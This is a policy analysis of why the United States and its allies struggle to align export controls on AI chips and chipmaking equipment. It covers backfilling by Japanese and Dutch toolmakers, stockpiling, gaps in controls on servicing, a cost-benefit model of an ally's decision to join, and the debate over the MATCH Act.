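# Why the United States and its allies struggle to align export controls on AI technology

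## AI chips, the machines that make them, and how exports are controlled

Export controls are rules that require a government licence before certain goods, software, technology or services can go to certain places or customers. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended them to the chips used for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines that make those chips, to keep both out of China. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the US Commerce Secretary, said the United States was a couple of years ahead of China and "No way are we going to let them catch up," as quoted in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

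American firms design most AI chips. Making them requires factories, memory and machines from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, each of which has its own export law. The US government has spent four years trying to bring those laws into line with its own, with partial success.

### Why computing power matters

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly, and most of the work is multiplying big tables of numbers together. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia first built for computer games, do many of these multiplications at once, so they suit AI far better than ordinary processors.

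Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic, a common format in AI, doubled every 1.43 years. They also cite estimates that the computing demand of large models doubles every six to ten months. At those rates, demand grows roughly three- to sevenfold in the time it takes chip speed to double, and developers make up the difference by buying more chips. Developers who cannot buy them have to train smaller models, serve fewer users or make their software more efficient.

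*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the US chip rule in force since 19 November 2026, sets out the military argument for export controls. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs dual-use export controls, warns that a rival could use advanced models to develop better conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyber-espionage, disrupt computer networks and spread disinformation. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones used AI, because an executive order changed the term.) The same chips also run systems that recommend videos and clothes to shoppers. The rule exempts these "commercial recommender systems" from its new restriction on data centres, on the ground that they pose a lesser threat. The controls are hard to draw up in large part because both uses rely on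 the same hardware.

### One processor, several countries

The B300 is the fastest data-centre GPU that Nvidia released in 2025. Nvidia designs it in California and owns no chip factory. Design is the step where the United States leads most clearly, since Nvidia's nearest competitor, AMD, is also American. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best chip of 2025 slightly beat the B300 at 16-bit arithmetic, though they judge that Nvidia's software keeps the company dominant.

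Taiwan dominates fabrication, the process of building circuits on a thin disc of silicon (a wafer). The Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's recent chips using processes tailored to them.

South Korea leads in memory. A fast processor sits idle if data reach it slowly, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. The Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM, and the American firm Micron makes much of the rest. HBM has become more important over time because memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than computing speed. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's chips doubled only about every 3.3 years, less than half the pace of their computing speed.

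Packaging, the last step, takes place mainly in Taiwan. TSMC mounts the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a shared base with very fine wiring. The B300 joins two pieces of processor silicon because a single piece had come close to the largest area a chip factory can print at once. Packaging lines and memory plants have struggled to keep up with demand, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

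### The machines

A separate industry makes the equipment that chip factories use. Its best-known product is the lithography machine, which prints the circuit pattern. The machine uses ultraviolet light to project a shrunken image of the pattern onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths allow finer lines, so more transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) fit on each chip.

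Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that makes EUV machines, and it depends on two German suppliers, Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the lasers.

Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older kind, use light of 193 nanometres and keep a film of water between the last lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A single exposure is too coarse for the smallest features of a modern processor. A factory can get round this by splitting the pattern over several exposures, but this adds steps, causes more defects and raises the cost per chip. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has used this method to make fairly advanced chips for the Chinese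 technology company Huawei without EUV. Immersion DUV machines therefore matter a good deal to the argument between Washington and its allies. ASML sells most of them, and Nikon of Japan is the other established supplier.

Lithography only draws the pattern. Deposition tools lay down films, some of them a few atoms thick, and etching tools cut away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. Inspection tools look for faults between steps, since a flaw in an early layer can ruin the layers above it. A factory repeats this cycle dozens of times for each wafer, and production stops if the tool for any step is missing. The main makers of these tools are American (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Japanese (Tokyo Electron, among others). Only a handful of firms can make the tools for several of the steps. Export-control officials call such a step a chokepoint, because denying a buyer the tools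 for it stops the buyer's production.

The machines matter because China could answer a ban on foreign chips by making its own. So far it makes few. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's capacity to produce AI chips was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% by 2027. Chinese memory makers already produce an older generation of HBM and are quickly catching up with the leaders. Controls on equipment are meant to keep China's output small. The United States needs other governments' cooperation much more on equipment than on chip design.

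### How a licence requirement works

An item that needs an export licence can still be shipped if the government approves. Before shipping, the exporter checks what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and what for. If any of the answers means a licence is required, the exporter must apply to the government and wait for a decision. Officials decide under a stated review policy, which can matter as much as the licence requirement itself. A presumption of denial means they refuse unless there is a special reason to approve, while case-by-case review means they weigh each application on its facts.

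In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, which is one generation older than the B300, and equivalent chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. Sellers still needed a licence but now had some prospect of getting one. Among other conditions, the chips must undergo independent testing in a US laboratory before export, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Applications to send the same chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial. Two governments can therefore require a licence for the same item but treat the same Chinese buyer quite differently.

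CSIS sorts the US rules into four kinds, according to what triggers the requirement.

A list-based control covers the items on a published list. The US list is the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of item a code and a technical description. In October 2022 BIS added four codes for high-performance chips and for related equipment and software.

End-user controls cover sales to named organisations. The main US instrument is the Entity List, which includes Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the equipment maker Naura. Suppliers may need a licence to sell even ordinary goods to a listed firm.

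An end-use control covers unlisted items when they are meant for a specified purpose. Until 2022 the United States used such controls mostly against weapons of mass destruction. The October 2022 rules added the making of advanced chips in China, and defined "advanced" by technical thresholds, such as a manufacturing process of 16 nanometres or below for processors. An ordinary pump or valve could then need a licence if the exporter knew it was going to a factory making such chips.

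Services controls cover work such as installing, repairing or advising, even when the equipment itself is not controlled. Since October 2022, American citizens and companies have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China. This rule can apply to an American engineer who repairs a foreign machine in a Chinese factory, although no American product is involved. Because chipmaking machines need constant maintenance, controls on servicing also affect equipment that China bought years ago.

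Any of these controls, except those on end users, can also apply to a whole country. The October 2022 restriction on AI chips, for example, covered every buyer in China, from weapons laboratories to online shops.

### The US controls since October 2022

The rules of 7 October 2022 reversed nearly thirty years of trade policy, in CSIS's judgement. For chips they set two tests, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both. One was the speed of its connections to other chips, at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The other was a score for computing power, which regulators now call total processing performance (TPP):

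TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers involved

Nvidia's A100, then in wide use, performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the threshold of 4,800, so it needed a licence. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, which kept essentially the same silicon but had their connections slowed to below the limit. BIS conceded that such chips offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to train R1, the model whose release in January 2025 sent US technology shares down sharply.

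In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by dropping the connection test. The controls now applied to any chip that scored 4,800 or more, and to chips that scored 1,600 or more if they packed their performance into a small area. The same update extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment. Nvidia then designed another chip for the Chinese market, the much weaker H20.

On 2 December 2024 BIS issued two more rules. They added 140 companies to the Entity List, restricted HBM for the first time, and extended US controls to more foreign-made equipment under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, through which the United States claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with US technology. The memory threshold generally permits sales of the older HBM2 and blocks HBM2e and later versions.

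The United States has since moved to widen its chip controls and then to loosen them. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up licensing tiers for the whole world, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that, before this decision, the best chip on sale in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best one Nvidia could export to China. They found that the decision reduced the ratio to 3.54, the same as under the original 2022 rules. The ratio compares single chips, and China's total gain in computing power also depends on how many H200s it can buy.

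Chinese companies had been able to use advanced chips without importing them by renting foreign data centres. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200s, which is a small cluster for a frontier developer. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions are exempt from this second requirement.

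As of December 2026, a Chinese company can apply to import H200s with some chance of success, while its access to large foreign data centres depends on a licence. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended end-user controls to affiliates of listed firms, but it suspended that extension in November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

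Current efforts to change the controls on chipmaking equipment are in Congress. None of the main changes that BIS lists in its November rule concerns equipment. The US equipment controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024 went further than those of the allies, and a bill known as the MATCH Act would press the allies to catch up. 葉 (2026) reported from Taiwan on 5 December, in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, that the bill's supporters are trying to attach it to the annual defence bill and pass it before the year-end recess. It would give allied governments 150 days to adopt US standards on equipment, after which their companies would face penalties and limits on market access.

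A US official described the difficulty behind the bill shortly after the October 2022 rules took effect, telling Reuters that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". Sojun Park, a researcher at MIT, takes much the same view of the present rules in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026), arguing that the United States cannot slow China's progress substantially without the countries that produce memory chips and chipmaking equipment. Raimondo said in December 2024 that whenever she wrote a rule, she had to make sure that China could not simply buy the same thing from Japan, Korea or Europe.

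## Why one supplier's sales can undo another's controls

Raimondo was describing what officials call backfilling, which means selling a customer what another country's firms may no longer sell it. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary responsible for export controls, used the word at a congressional hearing in June 2025. As van Gerven (2025) reported in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs*, Kessler complained that allies' controls did not match American ones and threatened unilateral action if countries such as the Netherlands and Japan did not align theirs.

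### Switching suppliers

Suppose Washington stops Lam Research from selling an etching machine to a Chinese memory factory. The factory still has the money and the building, so it buys a machine from Tokyo Electron of Japan instead. Its engineers may need months to run test wafers and adjust their process, because two makers' machines never behave quite alike, but then production goes ahead. The control has delayed China a little, and the sale and years of service income have gone to Tokyo Electron instead of Lam.

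Backfilling also happens with parts. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List cannot get American parts but can get many equivalents from Europe and Japan (*China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*). He thinks this hurts American companies while their Chinese competitors carry on.

Another supplier's sales cannot undo a control when the buyer has no alternative, as with EUV machines, which only ASML makes. The Dutch government can cut off that supply by itself. It did so in July 2019, when American officials persuaded it to cancel a licence to ship EUV equipment to SMIC, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

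Etching and deposition are at the other extreme. Applied Materials, Lam and Tokyo Electron all sell deposition and etching tools, the Dutch firm ASM makes specialised deposition tools, and the Chinese firms Naura and AMEC are growing fast. A ban by any one government mostly shifts orders to other suppliers. Immersion DUV lies in between. ASML is far ahead of Nikon, but both sell the tools, so the Dutch and Japanese governments would both have to act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the Dutch share of the world market for lithography tools rose by 11 percentage points between 2019 and 2024, while Japan's share fell by about as much.

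Sales by Tokyo Electron and ASML can undermine American controls in different ways, though American officials tend to complain about the two companies together. Tokyo Electron can take an order that Lam had to refuse. ASML's lithography sales don't replace American sales, because no American company makes a competing machine. They matter because the United States cannot cut off access to lithography by restricting its own firms.

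### An ally's choice as an inequality

A government that is thinking of joining a control has to weigh the delay to China against what its own country would lose. As an illustration, it joins if

b × Δ > π + g + p × R

Here b is the value the government puts on each year of delay to China, and Δ is the delay, in years, that its own joining adds. π is the profit its firms lose on existing sales to China, and g is the extra profit they forgo by not backfilling for suppliers that have already stopped selling there. The chance that China retaliates is p, and R is the loss that retaliation would cause. Governments differ on b because they judge the threat from China differently, and on π because they sell different things there. China's legal and economic means of retaliating determine p and R.

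In this example with invented numbers, firms in countries A and B make interchangeable machines. If both countries stop selling, they delay China by 2 years. If only one stops, the delay is 0.2 years, about as long as a factory needs to switch suppliers. For both countries, π = 2, g = 1, p = 0.25 and R = 4, with money in billions of dollars.

Country A values a year of delay at b = 4. If B joins, A's joining adds 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 years, worth 4 × 1.8 = 7.2 to A. The cost to A is 2 + 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 4, so A joins too. Country B has the same costs but values a year at only b = 1. Joining is worth 1.8 to B, less than the cost of 4, so B stays out whatever A does.

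That changes A's decision. Acting alone, A would get 0.2 years of delay, worth 0.8, at a cost of 3. The term g drops out because B has given up no sales for A to take over. A therefore imposes no controls either. The table gives each country's net result compared with no controls at all.

| | Result for A | Result for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both join | +5 | −1 |
| Only A joins | −2.2 | +1.2 |
| Only B joins | +1.8 | −2.8 |
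| Neither joins | 0 | 0 |

Joint controls would bring the two countries a combined gain of 4, yet they end up with no controls. A could fix this by paying B to join. B needs at least 2.2, because it gains 1.2 by staying out while A acts and loses 1 by joining. A can afford up to 5, its whole gain from joint controls. Any payment between 2.2 and 5 leaves both better off than having no controls. With a payment of 3, each country gains 2.

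The payment need not be cash. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP's report on the five largest toolmakers, suggests lower tariffs for allies and joint investment in the equipment industry. A could also get B to join by credibly threatening a penalty of more than 2.2 for staying out, but B would then be 1 worse off than with no controls. The MATCH Act depends on this kind of threat.

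Even willing partners need to trust each other. If B also valued a year of delay at 4, both countries would want joint controls, but whichever moved first would lose 2.2 if the other failed to follow. With these numbers, a country would act alone only if it valued a year at more than 15. The United States did act first in October 2022, so either it puts a very high value on delay or it expected its allies to catch up. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* gives some evidence for the second explanation, describing a US habit of adopting stricter rules first and giving the Netherlands and Japan time to match them.

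Having only one supplier removes the backfilling problem but not the other problems. If B alone could make the machine, its ban would achieve the full 2 years without help. B would value that at 2 but lose 3 through forgone profit and expected retaliation, so it would still refuse. Washington had to persuade only one government on EUV, but it still needed that government's agreement.

### Sales to companies on US lists

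The best evidence of backfilling is the 2022 to 2024 sales data that the House Select Committee obtained from Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron. These five companies hold an estimated 80–85% of the world market. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five in 2024, up 66% from 2022. The committee then looked at sales to "restricted" Chinese companies, meaning those on the Entity List, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or a Treasury list that limits investment.

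In 2024 the three American firms together sold $786 million of equipment to companies already on one of these lists. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. The American total had fallen 56% since 2022, while the combined Japanese and Dutch total had more than tripled.

Some of that increase comes from growth in the lists rather than backfilling. After the United States added YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022, for example, even an ordinary repeat order from YMTC counted as a sale to a restricted company. Two of the three lists do not limit exports at all, and the committee does not accuse any of the five firms of breaking the law. ASML's figure is the largest but consists mainly of lithography, where it had no American competitor to replace. Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion is a better guide to backfilling, but it is an upper limit, since some of those customers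 would have bought Japanese machines anyway.

The American firms look less restrained when the committee counts sales to every company that was on a list by February 2025, including those that Washington had not yet listed at the time of the sale. By this measure, two of the American firms earned 20% of their 2024 revenue from such companies, against 19% for ASML and Tokyo Electron. Lam's sales to the group rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $3.7 billion in 2024, while its sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million. The committee suspects that some of the new customers were standing in for the old ones. End-user controls can therefore fail when an unlisted company buys in place of a listed one, as well as when another supplier makes the sale, and allied cooperation would fix only the supplier problem.

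### Buying ahead of the controls

When allies adopt controls late, the buyer has time to stock up. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, before the Dutch and Japanese controls had taken full effect.

The Netherlands did not require licences for older immersion DUV machines until September 2024, according to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, and Chinese firms also hurried to buy these before the rules changed. The House Select Committee found that Chinese orders for one of these machines, ASML's NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for two newer models, which the Dutch had already restricted, dropped to zero. China bought 26% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024.

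CSIS calls this "pulling demand forward". BIS had said since 2022 that it would update its rules every year, so Chinese factories had good reason to buy early. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb what they had bought and would soon buy less, which suggests that many machines had not yet been installed. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have enough DUV machines in stock for three years of expansion. A stockpile reduces Δ in the inequality, so an ally that joins late gives up nearly as much as it would have by joining early but gets less delay in return.

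Hoarding explains only part of the buying, though, because the predicted slump was slow to come. ASML reported that its DUV business in China was stronger than it had expected in 2025. The industry association SEMI counted $135 billion of equipment spending worldwide that year, and subtracting the other regions leaves about $49 billion for China, still the largest market. Much of the buying was for new factories to make older kinds of chips, and China would probably have built those factories anyway.

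Chinese customs figures give some idea of where the machines came from. TrendForce's *China's 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025) puts total imports for 2024 at $47.1 billion, 30% of it from Japan. Nikkei Asia analysed the 2025 figures.

| Shipped from | Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment | Change on a year earlier | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | $14.3 billion in 2024; $6.4 billion in the first half of 2025 | down 2.9% in the first half of 2025 | TrendForce |
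| Netherlands | about $35 billion over 2020–2025 | | Nikkei Asia |
| Singapore | $5.7 billion in 2025 | up more than 17% | Nikkei Asia |
| Malaysia | $3.4 billion in 2025 | more than doubled | Nikkei Asia |
| United States | about $2 billion in 2025 | down more than 34% | Nikkei Asia |

The fall in American shipments seems to reflect a shift to factories abroad more than sales lost to competitors. Japanese shipments also fell over the whole of 2025, according to China Economic Review's *Japan's chip exports to China rise in 2025 despite geopolitics* (2026). Shipments grew from Singapore and Malaysia, where American toolmakers have built factories. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA earned nearly $19 billion from China in their 2025 financial years, more than nine times the value of direct shipments from the United States.

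The three American firms had been moving production abroad for years. CSIS found that their equipment sales to China were 1.1 times exports of such equipment from American soil in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the firms had originally moved much of this production to legally avoid controls that covered only goods leaving the United States. In effect, the firms were replacing their own restricted exports with equipment made abroad, until Washington extended its rules to more foreign-made equipment.

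ASML and Tokyo Electron both forecast a smaller Chinese share of their sales for 2026. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales, down from 29% in 2025, as Zhang (2026) reported in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. Tokyo Electron earned more than 40% of its revenue in China in its 2025 financial year and expected about 35% in the next, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. China's share can fall even if sales there do not, because orders for AI chip factories elsewhere have soared. ASML's chief executive said in October 2026 that Chinese demand remained strong and that new factories would support it in 2027 and beyond.

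### The servicing gap

The allies' controls also differ from the American ones on servicing machines already in China. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at their customers' factories full time to carry out preventive maintenance, recalibrate the machines, trace faults and replace worn parts. The laser in a DUV machine, for example, eventually runs down, and an engineer has to install a new one, usually from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton of Japan. Toolmakers also teach customers how to get more out of their machines. Before October 2022, they sometimes developed advanced manufacturing processes for Chinese clients under contract, industry sources told CSIS.

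The US services control stops American firms from servicing production lines at advanced Chinese factories without a licence. As of November 2024, they could still service lines making older chips, according to CSIS. Dutch and Japanese firms face no equivalent general ban. The US rule does cover their American staff, though, and some Chinese customers now insist that foreign suppliers remove US citizens from their supply chains.

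Accounts conflict on what the Dutch and Japanese governments allow in practice. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, writes that both let their companies service equipment in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips, including machines the governments would no longer license for sale. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* says both governments have taken "often discreet steps" to restrict the supply and servicing of such factories.

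Both accounts may be partly right, because a government can refuse particular licences without announcing a policy. It is fairly clear that neither country had a general ban on servicing in early December 2026. The House Select Committee found that no ally had measures comparable to the American ones. IO+ reported in November 2026 that more than 300 ASML systems were operating in China and that the MATCH Act would introduce a servicing ban. The act was still a bill on 4 December, when the Dutch prime minister said his cabinet would write to Congress about it, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026). The number of licences for advanced factories that the Dutch government has quietly refused is not public.

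Because Chinese factories have already stocked up on machines, restricting maintenance may now be more effective than restricting sales. According to IO+, the factories' yields (the share of chips that work) would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. ChinaTalk cites some experts who think the machines would stop working altogether within a year.

ChinaTalk itself doubts that the effect would be so drastic. Most of the field engineers are Chinese, hired locally by ASML, Tokyo Electron or their subcontractors, and would remain in China after their employers left. Chinese factories could offer them more money. Parts would be harder to replace, but Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply lasers, unauthorised vendors copy some components, and an industry executive told Nikkei Asia that Chinese firms already take consumable parts from one machine to repair another. Nobody has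 tested how long a factory full of advanced lithography machines could keep running this way. A servicing ban would probably reduce China's output well before stopping it, and would do so only if it covered parts as well as people.

### Would tighter controls slow China or help its toolmakers?

If the allies closed both gaps, Chinese factories would have fewer good machines and Chinese toolmakers would have more customers. Δ is the net result of these two effects. If the second effect were large enough, Δ could fall to zero or below, and joining would make no sense at any value of b.

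ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML has an interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible. New toolmakers improve by fixing the problems that arise when factories use their machines. Factories prefer proven foreign machines, but a ban takes that option away.

Fear of a ban can have the same effect. In 2019, when no significant US controls applied to it, YMTC had more than 800 people, some of them at its suppliers, working to remove American technology from its production. Naura's revenue rose from 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 to 27.14 billion in the first three quarters of 2025.

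Chinese machines made up about 35% of those installed in China's chip factories in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier (Wang 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). Their share by value was lower, at about 23% of purchases (이 2026, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*), which suggests that the Chinese machines are mostly the cheaper ones. CSIS had put the share for 2023 at between 9.6% and 15%. 이 attributes the rise partly to American controls and partly to a worldwide shortage of equipment.

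CSIS makes the opposing case in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. Before the American controls, China had already called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors in a 2006 plan and, in 2015, set targets for equipment, including domestic immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. China also came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them without American controls in that industry, so continued sales do not reliably keep a Chinese industry small. CSIS accepts that the controls made China's government and companies more determined to build better machines, but notes that this does not mean they can. The rules of 2022 and 2023 also cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and expertise.

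Research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after 2022, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. CSIS suggests that the controls may have made it harder for the firms to get foreign help, or that the rush to stockpile foreign machines may have temporarily taken business from them. The second explanation supports Dassen, since it means foreign sales hold Chinese toolmakers back. The data don't show which explanation is right.

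China reportedly introduced a rule in December 2025 requiring chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, which opposes the MATCH Act, treats the rule as part of a drive that further restrictions would accelerate. But the rule could equally support the case for the Act, because Beijing imposed it while Chinese factories could still buy a great deal of foreign equipment, and it guarantees Chinese toolmakers customers whether or not the allies tighten their controls. Beijing might never have gone so far, however, without the controls of the previous three years. Neither reading can be proved, because there is no comparable China that never faced those controls.

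Domestic production meets only about 1% of China's need for lithography equipment, according to a CSIS analysis, which also reports that the Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung received one-year waivers to import foreign deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for their factories in China. CSET's *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026) puts Chinese firms' share of 2025 world sales at 10.2% for etching and cleaning tools, 9.8% for deposition tools and 0.2% for lithography tools. China missed its 2025 target for immersion DUV. The House Select Committee cites reports that SMIC was testing a Chinese prototype, but no Chinese company had yet produced a commercially viable machine.

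The case for closing the gaps in allied controls seems much stronger for lithography than for etching and deposition, at least for now. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, although they are probably slower and their makers could not quickly replace all the foreign ones. Tighter allied controls on these tools would give Chinese chipmakers a few difficult years and then leave the market to the Chinese toolmakers Naura and AMEC. China has no comparable lithography tools of its own, so losing access to ASML's machines and parts could hold back its advanced chipmaking for much longer.

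CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML, and memory chips are already scarce, so *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that cutting the two firms off would raise prices for data centres and consumer electronics everywhere. It favours continued sales, arguing that the United States loses leverage with each export it gives up. CSIS's earlier analysis reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that nothing will persuade China to stop replacing foreign equipment, and that half measures have almost all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits.

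Both arguments weaken as Chinese machines improve. A factory that can buy a good Chinese etching tool no longer depends on foreign sellers, so they lose their leverage over it, and it loses little if they all stop selling. Δ in etching and deposition is therefore likely to fall each year for Japan and the Netherlands, even if every other foreign supplier joins the controls.

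## How allied governments judge the threat from China

CSIS concluded in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* that the allies generally have the power to control at least some advanced chips and equipment. CSIS therefore attributes part of the gap with the United States to their willingness to act. In the inequality, willingness depends largely on b, the value a government puts on a year of delay to China, and b combines two judgements: how dangerous China is, and how much AI chips add to the danger. If D is the harm a government expects from China, in billions of dollars, and s is the share of it that a one-year delay in AI chips would prevent, then

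b = D × s

Suppose countries A and B in the earlier example agree that D is 40, but A puts s at 10% and B puts it at 2.5%. A then values a year of delay at 4 and B values it at 1, so B stays out, as before.

A government also has to judge whether denial works, which Δ represents. Suppose A persuades B that b should be 4. B still loses 4 by joining, so it refuses if it expects its own controls to add less than a year of delay, perhaps because Chinese toolmakers would replace the lost supply. Published threat assessments deal mostly with D, so they are a poor guide to what a government will do about exports.

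### The American case

The United States bases its case for export controls partly on China's weapons programs. BIS justified the October 2022 rule by linking chips to the supercomputers that China uses to develop nuclear weapons and missiles. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from early 2023, considers this link well founded because Wall Street Journal reporters had confirmed it from Chinese procurement documents and the US government uses its own supercomputers for the same work. But nuclear simulation is much older than modern AI and needs only a small fraction of the chips that commercial AI companies buy. On its own, this use would more easily justify cutting off certain laboratories than a whole country.

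American officials also argue for a countrywide control because a Chinese civilian buyer's promise about how it will use a chip gives little assurance. Under a policy known as military-civil fusion, China's government encourages civilian companies and universities to share their technology with the armed forces. The Dutch military intelligence service, MIVD, lends this argument some support by noting that Chinese law obliges all citizens, companies and organisations to help with intelligence work.

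The United States also wants a lead in AI for its own sake. In Allen's collection *The Post-October 7 World* (2023), in which experts from several countries explain their governments' views, the South Korean scholar Wonho Yeon traces how this aim grew. Washington had been content to keep China about two generations behind in chips. In July 2022, the research firm TechInsights reported that SMIC had made 7-nanometre chips using only DUV machines. That September, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that keeping a fixed gap was no longer enough and that the United States should widen it as far as possible in certain technologies.

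If the United States' security depends on keeping its lead over China in AI, every advanced chip in China does some harm, whoever buys it. A government that worries only about particular weapons has much less reason to block a sale to a Chinese online retailer.

### Disagreement in Washington

American politicians broadly agree that China is dangerous, but they disagree about what denying it technology achieves. Congress has mostly pushed for stricter controls, and the MATCH Act has sponsors in both parties. In April 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio about reports that ASML planned to ship certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of the year. According to the committee's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026), he asked Rubio to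 press the Dutch government to stop the shipments, and praised President Trump's first administration for recognising that lithography was crucial to competition in AI.

Trump's second administration has been less consistent. It has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and Park notes reports that officials also disagreed over the weaker H20. Officials who favour sales argue that Chinese developers who depend on American chips are easier to influence than those who have switched to Huawei. They can hold this view and still fear China as much as Moolenaar does, because it concerns Δ, not D.

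The disagreement between Congress and the White House makes it harder for allies to know which American judgement to match. A Dutch minister might accept everything Congress believes about China and still point out that the White House has approved sales of chips more powerful than any SMIC can make.

### The Netherlands

The Dutch government has had to make these judgements for longer than any other ally. In 2018 it licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. American officials looked for a way to block the sale, but an audit found too few American parts in the machine for US law to apply, so they had to persuade the Dutch to stop it. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes at least four rounds of talks, meetings between defence officials and an appeal from Secretary of State Mike Pompeo to the Dutch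 prime minister, Mark Rutte, in June 2019.

On 18 July, when Rutte visited the White House, American officials gave him a classified intelligence report on what could happen if China acquired ASML's technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and shortly after the visit the Dutch government decided not to renew it. Nobody outside the two governments knows what the report contained, so outsiders cannot tell whether evidence or pressure influenced the Dutch decision more.

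In a confidential 2020 memo, the Dutch Defence Ministry advised the foreign ministry never to license exports of EUV machines to China. It argued that such exports would make it much more likely that a NATO country would one day have to defend itself against weapons China had produced independently. The ministry gave a second reason, an "urgent appeal" from the United States, which it called the Netherlands' most important security partner. The newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad obtained the memo through a freedom of information request, as Euronews (2023) reported.

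By 2024 Dutch ministers were making the military argument in public. Geoffrey van Leeuwen, then trade minister, told parliament that China sought Dutch lithography expertise to become self-sufficient in military technology. He added that chips made with ASML's tools could go into advanced weapons and weapons of mass destruction, as Sterling reported for Reuters.

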